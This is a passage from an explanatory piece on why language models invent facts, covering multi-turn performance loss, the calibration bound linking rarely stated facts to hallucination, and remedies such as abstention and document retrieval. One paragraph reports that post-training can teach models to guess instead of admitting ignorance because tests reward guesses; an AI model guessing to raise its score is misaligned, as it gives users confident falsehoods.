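None of these teams tested base models, so their results cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Gemma's small loss suggests that training on web text does not always cause a large one. In the earlier MT-Bench comparisons, base models fell further behind their chat versions on the second turn, which suggests that post-training helps with later turns overall, though it may also do harm by favouring immediate answers. The test also contributes to the loss, because it does not tell the model that more information is coming. Someone who was asked only how long Jay needs would probably ask what he was doing.

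### Facts that the training text states only once

A model may also lack a fact because the web hardly mentions it. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that some models must then invent facts, even if every statement in their training text is true. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that about 30% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 30% are true. The argument uses an old estimate of how much a sample has missed. If the training text contains n statements of fact,

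share of facts still unseen ≈ (number of facts stated exactly once) / n.

Suppose a text gives 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. The next birthday from the same source then has about a 20% chance of being one that the text did not contain. A calibrated model must leave about 20% of its probability for such birthdays. It has no way to know which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. Leaving out some small corrections, the result is

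rate of invention ≥ share of facts stated once − miscalibration.

The argument covers only arbitrary facts. There is no statistical reason for a model to invent sums or other facts that follow a rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models are seldom wrong about often-repeated facts, such as Einstein's birthday. It separately lists other sources of error, including models that are bad at a task like counting letters, and false training text, such as the popular myths discussed earlier.

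The formula also shows that a developer can avoid the result by making the model less calibrated. Miao and Kearns did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by concentrating probability on facts that the model had learned well, and the model invented fewer facts. Generating text at a low temperature also moves a model's output away from the frequencies in its training text, so the bound does not apply to most chatbots as people use them.

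A model can also decline to answer. The 2025 version of the argument counts only questions that the training text answers with something other than "I don't know". Web text probably contains too few admissions of ignorance, because people who don't know an answer rarely write a page to say so. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but it can also teach it to guess, because guessing can only raise the score on a test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

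A conversation can stay coherent after a model invents a birthday, but the invented date stays in the context, where the model may treat it as something the speaker knew. The most direct remedy is to let the model look the fact up. When Handa and Azad gave models complete questions, access to documents raised the models' average score from 23 to 44 out of 100.
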